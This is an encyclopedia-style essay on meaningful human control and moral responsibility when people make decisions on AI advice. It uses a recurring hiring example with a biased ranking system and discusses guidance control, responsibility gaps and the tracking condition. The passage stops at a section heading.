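# Meaningful human control over decisions made with AI advice

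## A human decision made on a machine's advice

A decision involving a machine is under meaningful human control when a person governs it closely enough to be fairly held responsible for the result. Being in the room or performing the last physical step is not enough. Campaigners against autonomous weapons coined the phrase in 2013, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and medical diagnosis software.

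Most of the early writing concerned machines that act by themselves. The same worry arises, less obviously, in the more ordinary case where a machine recommends and a person decides. A judge may read a risk score before passing sentence, or a personnel manager may open a list of applicants that software has already ranked. A person makes the decision in both cases, but it may be unclear whether they were still responding to the facts of the case or only to the recommendation, and whether others can fairly blame them if the decision turns out badly.

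### The adviser and the decider

A *decision support system* is an AI system that recommends, ranks or scores options while a person makes the decision. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) dates the first such systems to the 1960s and distinguishes them from systems meant to replace people. His examples include COMPAS, which estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend; VioGén, which Spanish police use to gauge the risk of repeated gender-based violence; and Lavender and Maven, which recommend military targets. Promoters expect these systems to make decisions faster and more consistent, and to catch patterns that people miss.

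An *advised decision* is one that a person makes after receiving a machine's recommendation. Whether a decision qualifies depends on who makes it, however sophisticated the software is. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who receives a recommendation and makes the final choice, from a human *on* the loop, who learns of the system's decision before it takes effect and can step in. In a fully automated process, nobody does either. A ranking program advises a manager who must approve each rejection, but the same program replaces the manager if the bottom half of the list are sent rejection letters without anyone looking.

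Baum and colleagues also give the example that much of the later argument uses. Herbert, a personnel manager, has to fill a senior post. A system ranks the applicants, and Herbert has the final say. One applicant, April, is a Black woman, and the system recommends against her without giving an explanation. Herbert knows that the system passed accreditation and has no particular reason to distrust it, but a bias against Black women has pushed April down the list.

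Herbert *follows* the adviser if he drops April and *overrules* it if he keeps her. If he had already read her application and counted her among the best three, the recommendation is *contrary advice*, meaning that it conflicts with what he judged best before he saw it.

### Two conditions and three senses

Philosophers commonly place two conditions on moral responsibility. The *control condition* requires that a person be able to govern what they do, and the *epistemic condition* requires that they be in a position to know what they are doing. Matthias combined these conditions in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that an agent is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely form a decision and choose among alternatives based on those facts.

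Some definitions of control are stronger than others. Herbert plainly has control in the weaker sense, since he can choose whether to click "reject". Guidance control, an influential stronger definition, also requires that he be able to recognise reasons and act on them. Under that definition, it matters whether anything in April's application could have changed what he did.

People usually know what they are doing in some sense, so whether they meet the epistemic condition depends on how the action is described. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a woman turns on a light and, through a combination of circumstances nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Her one action can be described as flipping a switch, turning on a light or electrocuting a man. She is responsible for it under the first two descriptions but not the third, because she could not have known that she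 would electrocute him. The condition requires only that a person be in a position to know, so people cannot escape responsibility by choosing not to find out, and someone whose ignorance is their own fault may still be indirectly responsible for its consequences. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April's application, but he may not be in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, because a bare ranking gives him little evidence of it.

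The word "responsible" is ambiguous. Kozlovski shows this with a version of the story in which Herbert has no adviser. Herbert interviews the applicants, hires Abigail and turns April down. April complains, and a panel finds Herbert responsible for discrimination. The panel could mean any of three things by "responsible".

*Attributability* is responsibility for an act that expresses the person's own values, so the panel would be judging Herbert as someone who discriminates. *Answerability* means that others can ask the person to justify the act. Herbert must give the panel his reasons because he ran the interviews and made the choice. *Accountability* means that others may blame or sanction the person. The panel may reprimand Herbert because he knew what he was doing, controlled it and has no excuse.

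A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A clerk who reluctantly applies a harsh company rule can explain her decision, and might even deserve some blame for it, although it reveals little about what she values. Such cases are more likely when there is an adviser, because the person who signs the decision may be unable to give the reasons behind it. A claim that advice removes "responsibility" is therefore unclear until one knows which sense its author means. Baum and colleagues use the word to mean accountability.

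### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias arrived at the idea by considering the operating manual, which describes what a machine will do in normal use. By starting the machine according to the manual, the operator accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. One of the two is nearly always responsible, except in accidents, whose costs society spreads through taxes and insurance.

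Machines that keep learning after delivery do not fit this division. Matthias imagined an office lift that adjusts its own parameters to the building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this failure, even with a mathematical proof that the algorithm would perform well in the long run, and no operator gave a faulty command. Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unjust, but he also thought that society could not realistically give up such machines.

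Baum and colleagues give two reasons why a responsibility gap matters. The first is that a manager who may face blame has a motive to be diligent. The second is justice, which they illustrate by comparing April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but many people had a hand in setting up and using the system that harmed April, so it seems that she ought to be able to resent someone and demand an apology or amends. An explanation alone would not give her that. The argument from justice seems stronger, since exposure to blame might only make managers more defensive rather than more careful. Baum and colleagues grant that both arguments need further defence. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

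Matthias considered the obvious remedy, putting a person back into the process, in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismissed this "trivial solution" because the program was meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist. He added that the machines would be unnecessary if each could have its own expert.

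That last step is less convincing now, because courts and police forces use systems designed to work alongside a qualified person, on the grounds that the two together may do better than the person alone. But Matthias also wrote that supervision is impossible when the machine has an informational advantage over its operator. This applies directly to advice, because an adviser is most useful when it has detected something the person missed, which is also when the person is least able to check it.

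Baum and colleagues still defend the human in the loop, largely because the alternatives are worse. Suppose that a fully automated system had excluded April. The developers, the accreditors and the managers who bought the system would all have contributed, so it would be hard to find any one of them at fault. They may all have blamelessly failed to foresee the error, since even a well-tested system can fail on an unusual combination of features. It may even have been the least biased system that anyone could build. Herbert, however, sees the recommendation in April's own case and can reject it, which makes him a candidate for direct responsibility. To be responsible, he must also meet the epistemic condition.

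Baum and colleagues allow exceptions. They think it may be right to accept the gap when a decision must come too fast for any useful handover, as in some driving emergencies, or when little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

### Where the phrase came from

People concerned about weapons had meanwhile run into the same difficulty. In March 2013 a British minister assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that reports possible targets to a supervisor, and said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal.

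Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so requiring "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from a British organisation that works on weapons policy, therefore called for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack, with three requirements. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. They must also have adequate information, including information on why any specific object "has been suggested as a target". This third requirement already concerns advice, since it means that a person given a suggested target also needs the grounds for the suggestion.

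In a background paper for a United Nations meeting, Article 36 (2016) reduced the case for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

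The best-known version of the button example comes from *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a primer from an American think tank. A person sits in a room with instructions to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires the weapon but does not have meaningful control over it. Horowitz and Scharre compare this person with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and a computer will steer the missile. They consider the pilot to be in control because the pilot combines the readings with an understanding of the weapon and the situation, and judges whether this attack is lawful and appropriate.

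The comparison shows that a person can rely on a machine's output and still have control. Herbert may rely on a ranking and still be more like the pilot than like the person with the light bulb. How much he must know is harder to say. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning body, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked this since at least the invention of the catapult, and ask only for enough information to judge whether the act is lawful. They argue partly that states would never adopt a definition that outlawed weapons already in uncontroversial use, which is a sensible constraint on a treaty but a weaker one on a theory of responsibility.

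Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the first full philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They explain that being in the loop is not enough, because a person may be able to influence some parts of a process while the morally weightier parts run without them, or may lack the information or options to make any difference. Even a causal contribution may not be enough if the person cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or does not appreciate what the system can do. Their account sets two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole decision-making system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. *Tracing* requires at least one person who understands the system well enough, and accepts the role, to be responsible for what it does.

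The phrase "meaningful human control" has several meanings. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, uses it in the arms-control sense, to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. Horowitz and Scharre found that some people took it as a principle for designing weapons that comply with the existing laws of war, while others took it as an additional rule that could prohibit even a weapon that complied. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) describes a later, wider use, in which the phrase means whatever kind of control avoids responsibility gaps.

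"Meaningful human control" also leaves open who has control, and over what. In hiring, the designer controls the data the system learns from, Herbert controls what happens to its output, and a legislature may control whether employers can use such systems. April might want some control too. "Meaningful" can also describe the person, as when a hospital requires whoever checks a scan to be trained to read one.

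Article 36 was not troubled by the vagueness of "meaningful". It chose the word to mark a threshold that states would still have to define, and thought "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have needed defining too. Others would rather change the term. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published a proposal for "mindful human control", and reported that Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute prefers "meaningful human deliberation". Both terms shift attention from the person's power over the machine to the quality of the person's thinking, which is the difficulty when the machine only advises.

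The sense of meaningful human control tied to responsibility, which centres on the person who decides, fits advised decisions best. It leaves two questions open. The first is when an advised person still responds to the reasons in the case, as the pilot does, and when they have become the person watching the light bulb. The second is whether contrary advice preserves that person's accountability or undermines it. Disagreement might help, since it gives Herbert a reason to look at April's application again. But it might leave him worse off than having no advice, if he cannot tell whether the system made a mistake or noticed something he missed.

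## What it means for a person to respond to reasons

The fighter pilot and the person watching the light bulb both act on a machine's signal, but they seem to differ in what each would have done if the facts had been different. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of that difference, *guidance control*, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their account concerns ordinary human action and is part of their defence of the view that people can be responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. They define a person as having guidance control of an action when it comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A "mechanism" is whatever process leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit.

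### Control without alternatives

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that people control an action only if they could have done something else. He used a kind of example that is now named after him. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank plays the banjo because he wants to. Unknown to him, a demon called Jerry also wants him to play, and will manipulate him at the first sign that he is about to do anything else. Frank never shows such a sign, so Jerry doesn't intervene. Frank could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to play as freely as if Jerry did not exist.

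In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) calls genuine access to alternatives *regulative control*. Frank lacks it, but Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control. The test for guidance control is to hold fixed the process that actually led Frank to play, leave Jerry out, and change the reasons. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked for the guitar instead, Frank would have put the banjo down, so the process was sensitive to reasons. Fischer admits that these are intuitive considerations and not a strict proof, and some philosophers, including Carl Ginet, still hold that nobody is responsible for what they could not avoid.

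If Fischer is right, a working "overrule" button matters less than one might expect. Suppose the company's software would have silently blocked any attempt by Herbert to keep April on the list. If he studied her application and rejected it for reasons he found there, the block made no difference to his decision. And even a working button gives Herbert no control if no fact about April would have led him to press it.

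### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Responsiveness to reasons has two parts. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise that certain facts count for or against an act. *Reactivity* is the capacity to choose on the basis of a recognised reason and then act on that choice.

Fischer and Ravizza require more for receptivity than for reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out the definition in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. For a person to be receptive, there must be a range of possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the person recognises the reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, someone buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. If the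 same buyer would have seen nothing wrong with $6 million, the pattern makes no sense, and the buyer is probably not responsible for the purchase. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.

This combination is called *moderate* responsiveness because Fischer had found strong responsiveness too strict and weak responsiveness too lax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement explains that strong responsiveness would require people to act on every sufficient reason, so anyone who knowingly did wrong would lack control and escape responsibility. Weak responsiveness would include people whose sensitivity to reasons is insane, such as a dancer, Matilda, who would stop waltzing for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001. Matilda would be responsive enough if she would stop for $1,000 or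 more, even if she would keep dancing after hearing that her mother was badly hurt, while admitting that she ought to go and help.

A manager can fail to recognise a reason or fail to react to it. Herbert does the first if the ranking keeps him from noticing April's strengths. He does the second if he notices them but still clicks "reject" because overruling the system means filling in a form. Then he is like Matilda, and his reluctance to fill in the form does not excuse him.

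Requiring a mechanism to react to a reason in only one possible situation seems too generous. Fischer and Ravizza defend this condition by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but would have gone out if the house had been on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home but doubt that he is blameworthy. Fischer later said he was open to a stricter condition with "spheres of responsiveness", under which responsiveness only in the outer spheres would not be enough for responsibility. The stricter condition seems right for decisions made with AI advice. If Herbert would overrule the system only on learning that the applicant it recommended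 had robbed the company, he has very little control over what happens to April.

### Making the mechanism one's own

A process can respond to reasons and still not belong to the person. Fischer and Ravizza describe a peaceful woman, Judith, whom scientists secretly implant with a strong urge to hit her friend. She would resist the urge if that were the only way to prevent nuclear annihilation, so it is not irresistible. Fischer and Ravizza still deny that she is responsible for the attack, because the mechanism that produced it is not her own.

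People make a mechanism their own by *taking responsibility* for it. They must see that their choices affect the world, and accept that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. They must base these views on appropriate evidence. People normally come to take responsibility while growing up, and they take it for a kind of mechanism, not for each act.

Andrew Eshleman objected that people could then avoid responsibility by refusing to see themselves as fair targets. Fischer has said he would consider dropping that part of the condition. Without that part, a manager who knows that his click determines the outcome cannot disown the decision by insisting that the software made it.

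Ownership does not require Herbert to understand the software. Fischer and Ravizza say that people need not know everything about how a mechanism works or where its inputs came from. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. But they list subliminal persuasion and strong nudging among the influences that people have reason not to regard as their own. Herbert therefore keeps ownership when he can see the ranking, but he might lose it if the interface covertly steers him.

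*Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that ownership and responsiveness are enough for guidance control, even together. (Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement.) The paper describes someone who acts intentionally, through a responsive process for which they have taken responsibility, yet seems not to guide the action. If the example works, Herbert could own a process that includes a device and still not guide its results.

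### Three ways Herbert might have decided

The verdict on Herbert depends on which mechanism actually operated, because the test holds that mechanism fixed. In *unaided deliberation*, he weighs the application and the ranking makes no difference. In *deliberation with advice*, he weighs the ranking along with everything else. In a *habit of following*, he clicks whatever the system recommends.

The four variants below are illustrations. In the starting case, three applicants go forward to interview. April has never run a department, the system ranks her fourth, and Herbert would reject her by any of the three mechanisms. Each variant gives April six years' experience of running a department, enough that keeping her is clearly right. The variants differ in who can see that experience.

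1. Her CV lists it plainly. Herbert sees it, and the system moves her up to second.
2. She describes it in a covering letter, which the system does not process. Herbert reads the letter, but the system still ranks her fourth.
3. She gained it at a foreign firm, under a job title that means nothing to Herbert. The system has data on the firm and moves her up to second.
4. She describes it in the covering letter, but a bias in the system puts her last of sixty. If Herbert gives the ranking any weight, he supposes that it must reflect some serious flaw he has missed.

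| Illustration | Unaided deliberation | Deliberation with advice | Habit of following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both can see the experience | Keeps April | Keeps April | Keeps April |
| 2. Only Herbert can see it; she ranks fourth | Keeps April | Keeps April | Rejects April |
| 3. Only the system can see it | Rejects April | Keeps April | Keeps April |
| 4. Only Herbert can see it; she ranks last | Keeps April | Rejects April | Rejects April |

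Each kind of deliberation goes wrong once, in a way that is easy to understand. Fischer and Ravizza allow for some mistakes, so Herbert plausibly has guidance control whether or not he takes advice.

If Herbert follows the recommendation out of habit, he is not receptive to reasons, even though his decision changes in two of the four variants, because receptivity requires him to recognise the reason himself. When April moves up to second, he notices a new recommendation but learns nothing about the department she ran. A reliable recommendation is itself a reason, as evidence of her merit, if Herbert treats it as evidence. He would then stop relying on it if he learned that the system was unreliable. If he were acting from habit, he would carry on regardless, as would the person watching the light bulb.

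The fourth variant is the most troubling, because Herbert deliberates, sees the decisive fact, and lets a wrong ranking outweigh it. Experiments, discussed later, can show how often people do this.

If Herbert rejected April out of habit, the company cannot show that he controlled the decision by pointing out that he is an experienced manager who reads applications with care. That describes how he deliberates without AI advice. He may still be to blame for letting the habit form.

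### Responding to the case or adopting a policy

A person can be responsive to reasons in general and still be unable to recognise the one that matters in a particular case. Todd and Tognazzini object to guidance control on this basis. In their example, Tony slaps a man to amuse his friends. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, not this man's. Because his receptivity is otherwise regular, he meets the conditions for guidance control, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that his pattern of recognition is too incoherent for guidance control, but then they would also have to excuse him for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason.

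Todd and Tognazzini consider several repairs. One is to claim that anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise all of them, which is hard to believe. Another limits this claim to reasons of the same type, so that nobody could see one person's pain as a reason and not another's. This has some appeal, but the problem returns if we change the example so that Tony cannot recognise anyone's pain as a reason but can recognise all other reasons. They conclude that an adequate theory must at least require the person to be able to recognise the sufficient reason that was actually present.

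Michael McKenna and Paul Russell noticed a similar oddity about reactivity. If causes determine what people do, a wrongdoer facing the same reason in the same circumstances would ignore it again. So the evidence that wrongdoers can react to reasons comes from their reactions to reasons other than the one they are blamed for ignoring.

A biased AI system could give a sensible manager a blind spot like Tony's. Herbert might respond well to the merits of every applicant except those the system marks down, and his overall record would still look excellent. The comparison is imperfect, because Tony *cannot* recognise the reason, while Herbert may just fail to. If a second reading of April's letter would have been enough for Herbert to recognise it, he had the capacity and did not use it.

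*Case-level responsiveness* is the ability to recognise and act on the reasons in a particular case. *Policy-level responsiveness* is the ability to adopt, keep or abandon a policy of following an adviser as the reasons for that policy change. Suppose Herbert checks the system's record, finds that it chooses better than he does, and decides to follow it, but would stop if an audit found bias. He responds to good reasons for the policy, but nothing in April's application would have changed his decision about her.

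The best argument for counting a person as responsive to reasons in each case because they were responsive when they chose the policy is that they may have good reason to distrust their own judgement in the moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe systems that steer aircraft away from collisions, to which pilots defer by default in split-second emergencies. A pilot who stopped to reconsider each warning would be responding to more of the facts, but might well crash more often. People also accept responsibility for what they do under arrangements they chose earlier. Fischer and Ravizza hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, even though the driver was no longer responsive to reasons at the wheel.

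The best argument against it is that the reasons for a policy concern its results over many cases, while April's complaint concerns one. If the system is right about 95 applicants in 100, that is a reason to use it but does not explain what was wrong with her application. The comparison with the drunk driver is also weaker than it first appears, because anyone who drinks before driving can foresee a crash, whereas Herbert checked the system and may have had no way to foresee that it would discriminate. He would then be responsible for adopting the policy, and perhaps for the errors he knew to expect, but not for discriminating against April.

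The policy of relying on the system seems easier to justify in the cockpit than in the personnel office, partly because Herbert has time to read. The pilots' policy also allows exceptions, such as when the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously overriding the system, so they can still respond to some facts about the particular emergency. A policy without exceptions makes Herbert responsible for relying on the system, but it leaves nobody responding to the reasons in April's case, unless one counts the system as part of the mechanism, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do in their tracking condition.

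### Choosing the mechanism to suit the verdict

So far, the verdict on Herbert has depended on how one describes the mechanism behind his decision. Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no worked-out theory of what makes two mechanisms the same or different. They sort mechanisms in ways that seem natural, try to do so consistently, and ask readers to check that they have. They think it clear enough, for instance, that ordinary reasoning is a different kind of mechanism from reasoning with an implanted desire.

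Critics worry that this lets a philosopher pick whichever mechanism gives the desired result. One disputed example is Brown, who is addicted to a pleasurable drug called Plezu and would resist it only if a very strong reason gave him much more energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza say that with the extra energy, a different mechanism would be operating. McKenna replies that Brown could equally be said to have a single mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza need to avoid that reading because it would undermine their claim that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason.

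The same dispute could arise over Herbert. Suppose he clicks through recommendations all morning, but would have read April's application properly if a colleague had phoned to praise her. His employer could say that he was exercising professional judgement throughout, and that this judgement was responsive to reasons because the call would have changed how he read the application. April could say that he rejected her out of habit, and that the call would have made him deliberate instead.

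Ishtiyaque Haji offers a more principled way to decide. He holds fixed the person's scheme of values and the desire that moved them to act, and counts a desire as the same only if the sources of its strength are the same. If Herbert's strongest desire was to clear the list before lunch, we imagine the phone call with that desire unchanged and ask whether he would have opened the application. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fischer and Ravizza could accept this as a friendly amendment.

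The objection is also less damaging for advised decisions than for addiction, because we often have independent evidence of which process led to the decision. Computer logs may record whether Herbert opened the covering letter, how long he spent on it, and whether he has ever overruled the system. These records will not settle every case, but they make some descriptions of what he did very hard to defend.

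### The agent and the circumstances

Another response is to attribute responsiveness to the agent instead of a mechanism. Ginet suggested asking whether "the agent as he actually was" would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons, and McKenna has also defended an agent-based theory. Fischer found Ginet's proposal attractive but suspected that the old problem would return, since one must still say which features belong to the agent as he actually was. Herbert's case supports this suspicion. If those features include the habit he had slipped into that morning, the question is much the same as before. If they exclude it, the question is about his general competence, which the company cited in its defence.

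Carolina Sartorio also doesn't appeal to mechanisms. She looks only at the actual causes of an action, but counts the absence of reasons among them, so that Frank played the banjo partly because Jimi did not ask him to stop. Her view lets us state the difference between deliberation and habit in the starting case. If Herbert deliberated, he rejected April partly because her application showed no experience of running a department. If he followed the ranking out of habit, that absence affected him only through the ranking. But to find out which was true, we would probably have to ask the same questions about what he would have done.

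Manuel Vargas departs further from Fischer and Ravizza in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He argues that free will depends on a person's circumstances as well as on the person, so someone can have the capacities to recognise moral considerations and act on them in one setting and lack them in another. Herbert may be able to respond to April's merits when he has ten applications and an afternoon, but not when he has three hundred and an hour. This view seems to suit advised decisions better than a search for the right process inside his head, and it draws attention to the employer, who sets the workload.

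Situationist psychology, which studies how strongly small features of a setting affect behaviour, gives one reason for taking circumstances seriously. Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, grants that this research threatens theories based on responsiveness to reasons, but argues that they can largely meet the threat by giving up some familiar assumptions about agency. He also accepts that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. Herbert may therefore still have to explain why he never asked for more time, which addresses the worry that he could always excuse himself by blaming the workload.

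*Beyond the Moral Influence Theory* makes a more fundamental criticism of Vargas's test for whether a wrongdoer was able to respond to reasons. The test depends on what the person would have done in other situations, and the paper argues that it is redundant because nobody can fill in those details without first settling the questions the test should answer. That may be a fair complaint about a single past crime, but people make many advised decisions, under conditions that an employer can reproduce. The employer could add invented applications to the pile, some with a decisive fact in the covering letter and a misleading rank, and count how often managers notice the fact. The employer would still have to make a moral judgement about how often is enough, but could run the trial without first deciding whether Herbert is to blame. If hardly any manager with an hour for three hundred applications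 finds the planted letters, Herbert probably could not have been expected to find April's.

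## The tracking condition: whose reasons the decision must follow

Fischer and Ravizza looked for responsiveness to reasons in a process inside one person. If Herbert follows the ranking out of habit, they would find little of it in him. But he and the software produce the decision about April together, and the software might respond very well to the applicants' merits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore take responsiveness to reasons, one half of guidance control, and require it of everything that produces a decision: the people, their tools and the institutions around them.

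### From a person to a system

They justify this step with a view from cognitive science, associated with Andy Clark and David Chalmers, that a person's mind can extend into objects outside the brain. If a computer can be part of the mechanism through which someone acts, it makes sense to ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons. They also hold that a person can control a distant outcome through many layers of machinery, if the machinery reliably responds to that person's reasons.

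The tracking condition requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to demonstrate and verify that responsiveness. It does not specify whose reasons these are, only that they are human. A system might follow the reasons of legislators or its designers but not those of its operator.

The word "system" has a broad meaning here. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, count drivers, vehicles, roads, traffic law and political institutions as parts of one driving system. People can therefore sometimes improve tracking without changing the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a city could give automated cars their own lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a company whose software ranks senior applicants badly could use it only for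 junior posts.

### If the reason were different

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what "responsive" means. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final, with Federer about to beat Nadal. While you are in the kitchen, rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, turn off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

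Nozick's remedy was to require that a belief vary with the fact. The tracking condition puts reasons in the place of facts and behaviour in the place of belief, which gives two conditionals:

1. If the reason for an act were absent, the system would not perform the act.
2. If the reason were present, even in somewhat different surroundings, the system would perform it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) states that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behaviour.

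Both conditionals concern situations that have not arisen, so a good record cannot show that they are true. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an algorithm that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no mistakes, but it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Hiring software could similarly pick good managers for years by favouring one university, as long as good managers happened to have studied there.

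The system must track the facts, so that the people using it have correct beliefs, and it must also track those people's moral reasons and act on them. A hiring system could fail to track the facts by missing April's experience of running a department. It could fail to track the company's reasons by registering that experience but giving it no weight, even though the company wants experienced managers.

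Software that works with probabilities can still meet the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would set a threshold of reliability to suit the purpose, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) treats tracking as a matter of degree. The paper also distinguishes tracking from steering. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with someone's reasons, so people who never operate the system can be among its controllers.

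Read strictly, the two conditionals are as demanding as the strong responsiveness that Fischer rejected, because a manager who knowingly turned down the best applicant out of spite would fail them and so escape blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by allowing a system to track bad reasons. In their example, a commander uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon does not respond to many important moral reasons, but it does respond to the commander's own, so they count the attack as tracked and the commander as culpable. That verdict on the commander is right, but allowing bad reasons also means that very little follows from the condition until someone says which reasons are relevant.

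### The adviser, the person or the pair

It is fairly clear whose behaviour must vary with the reasons when a machine acts alone, but when it advises a person, the behaviour in question could be the machine's, the person's, or that of the two together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording best fits the last option, since they include both human operators and "interfaces that support decision-making" in the system that must track reasons.

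Suppose the software reads every document, including covering letters, and its ranking changes with every fact that ought to matter. Herbert approves whatever it recommends without opening an application. If April had run a department, the software would have moved her up and Herbert would have kept her. Together, Herbert and the software therefore track the reasons for and against April, although Herbert responds only to the ranking.

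The account seems to imply that this decision can be under meaningful human control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, requires only that some of the many people involved meet the tracking and tracing conditions. A designer or a director of the company might meet them, and the decision would then be under human control even though the person who made it exercised hardly any control.

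This is more credible than it sounds. April gets the decision her merits support, and perhaps a better one than a tired manager would have reached by reading carefully. The people who chose and tested the software can claim to control its results, much as someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature without watching the thermometer. But the claim that Herbert controls the decision is not credible. If the company told April that a manager had reviewed her application, it would mislead her.

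Writers who broadly accept the account agree about people in Herbert's position. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that someone who approves recommendations without enough information to assess them may lack the knowledge needed to be responsible for intervening or not. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, discuss a manager who has the final say over hiring but signs off on whatever the software recommends. They argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, nor their authority their ability. A manager who signs without looking has the authority to decide but has stopped using the ability that would justify it.

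Even if the adviser is that good, the condition requires tracking that people can demonstrate and verify. The wolves and huskies example shows that years of good results would not be enough to verify it. If Herbert never reads an application, nothing in his daily work will reveal that the software has been detecting the equivalent of snow. To find out, the company would have to test the software deliberately with applications that separate the right property from the wrong one.

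Now suppose the adviser gives poor advice. It ranks applicants by how long they have gone without a break in employment, which has little to do with the post. Herbert reads every application, forms his own view, and overrules the software whenever its ranking conflicts with that view. The adviser does not track the relevant reasons, but Herbert does, so the pair does too. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explicitly accept this kind of arrangement. Critics had objected that machines cannot recognise moral reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that this objection confuses the device with the system, because the people in a system can respond to moral reasons even if the device cannot.

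The decision is plausibly under control in this case, since Herbert could tell April exactly what counted against her. But the tracking depends on his attention. If he had three hundred applications and an hour to review them, he and the software might no longer track the relevant reasons at all. Tracking also depends on where in the process he comes in. If the software shows him only its top twenty applicants, he cannot correct a mistake about the one it placed twenty-first.

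Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that every element of a system, including the people, should respond to reasons as far as possible. They prefer to use tracking to compare designs rather than as a condition that a design passes or fails. The inattentive manager and the poor adviser would then each lower the score of the system they belong to, which explains what is wrong with both arrangements. This reading seems better for advised decisions, because the point of having two parties is that each may catch what the other misses.

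Any advised decision raises two separate questions: whether Herbert and his adviser together tracked the reasons, and whether Herbert tracked them himself. The first bears on whether April got a decision that fitted her case, and the second on whether Herbert can fairly take the blame. If the adviser is excellent and Herbert is inattentive, the pair tracks the reasons but Herbert does not.

### Reasons close to the act and reasons remote from it

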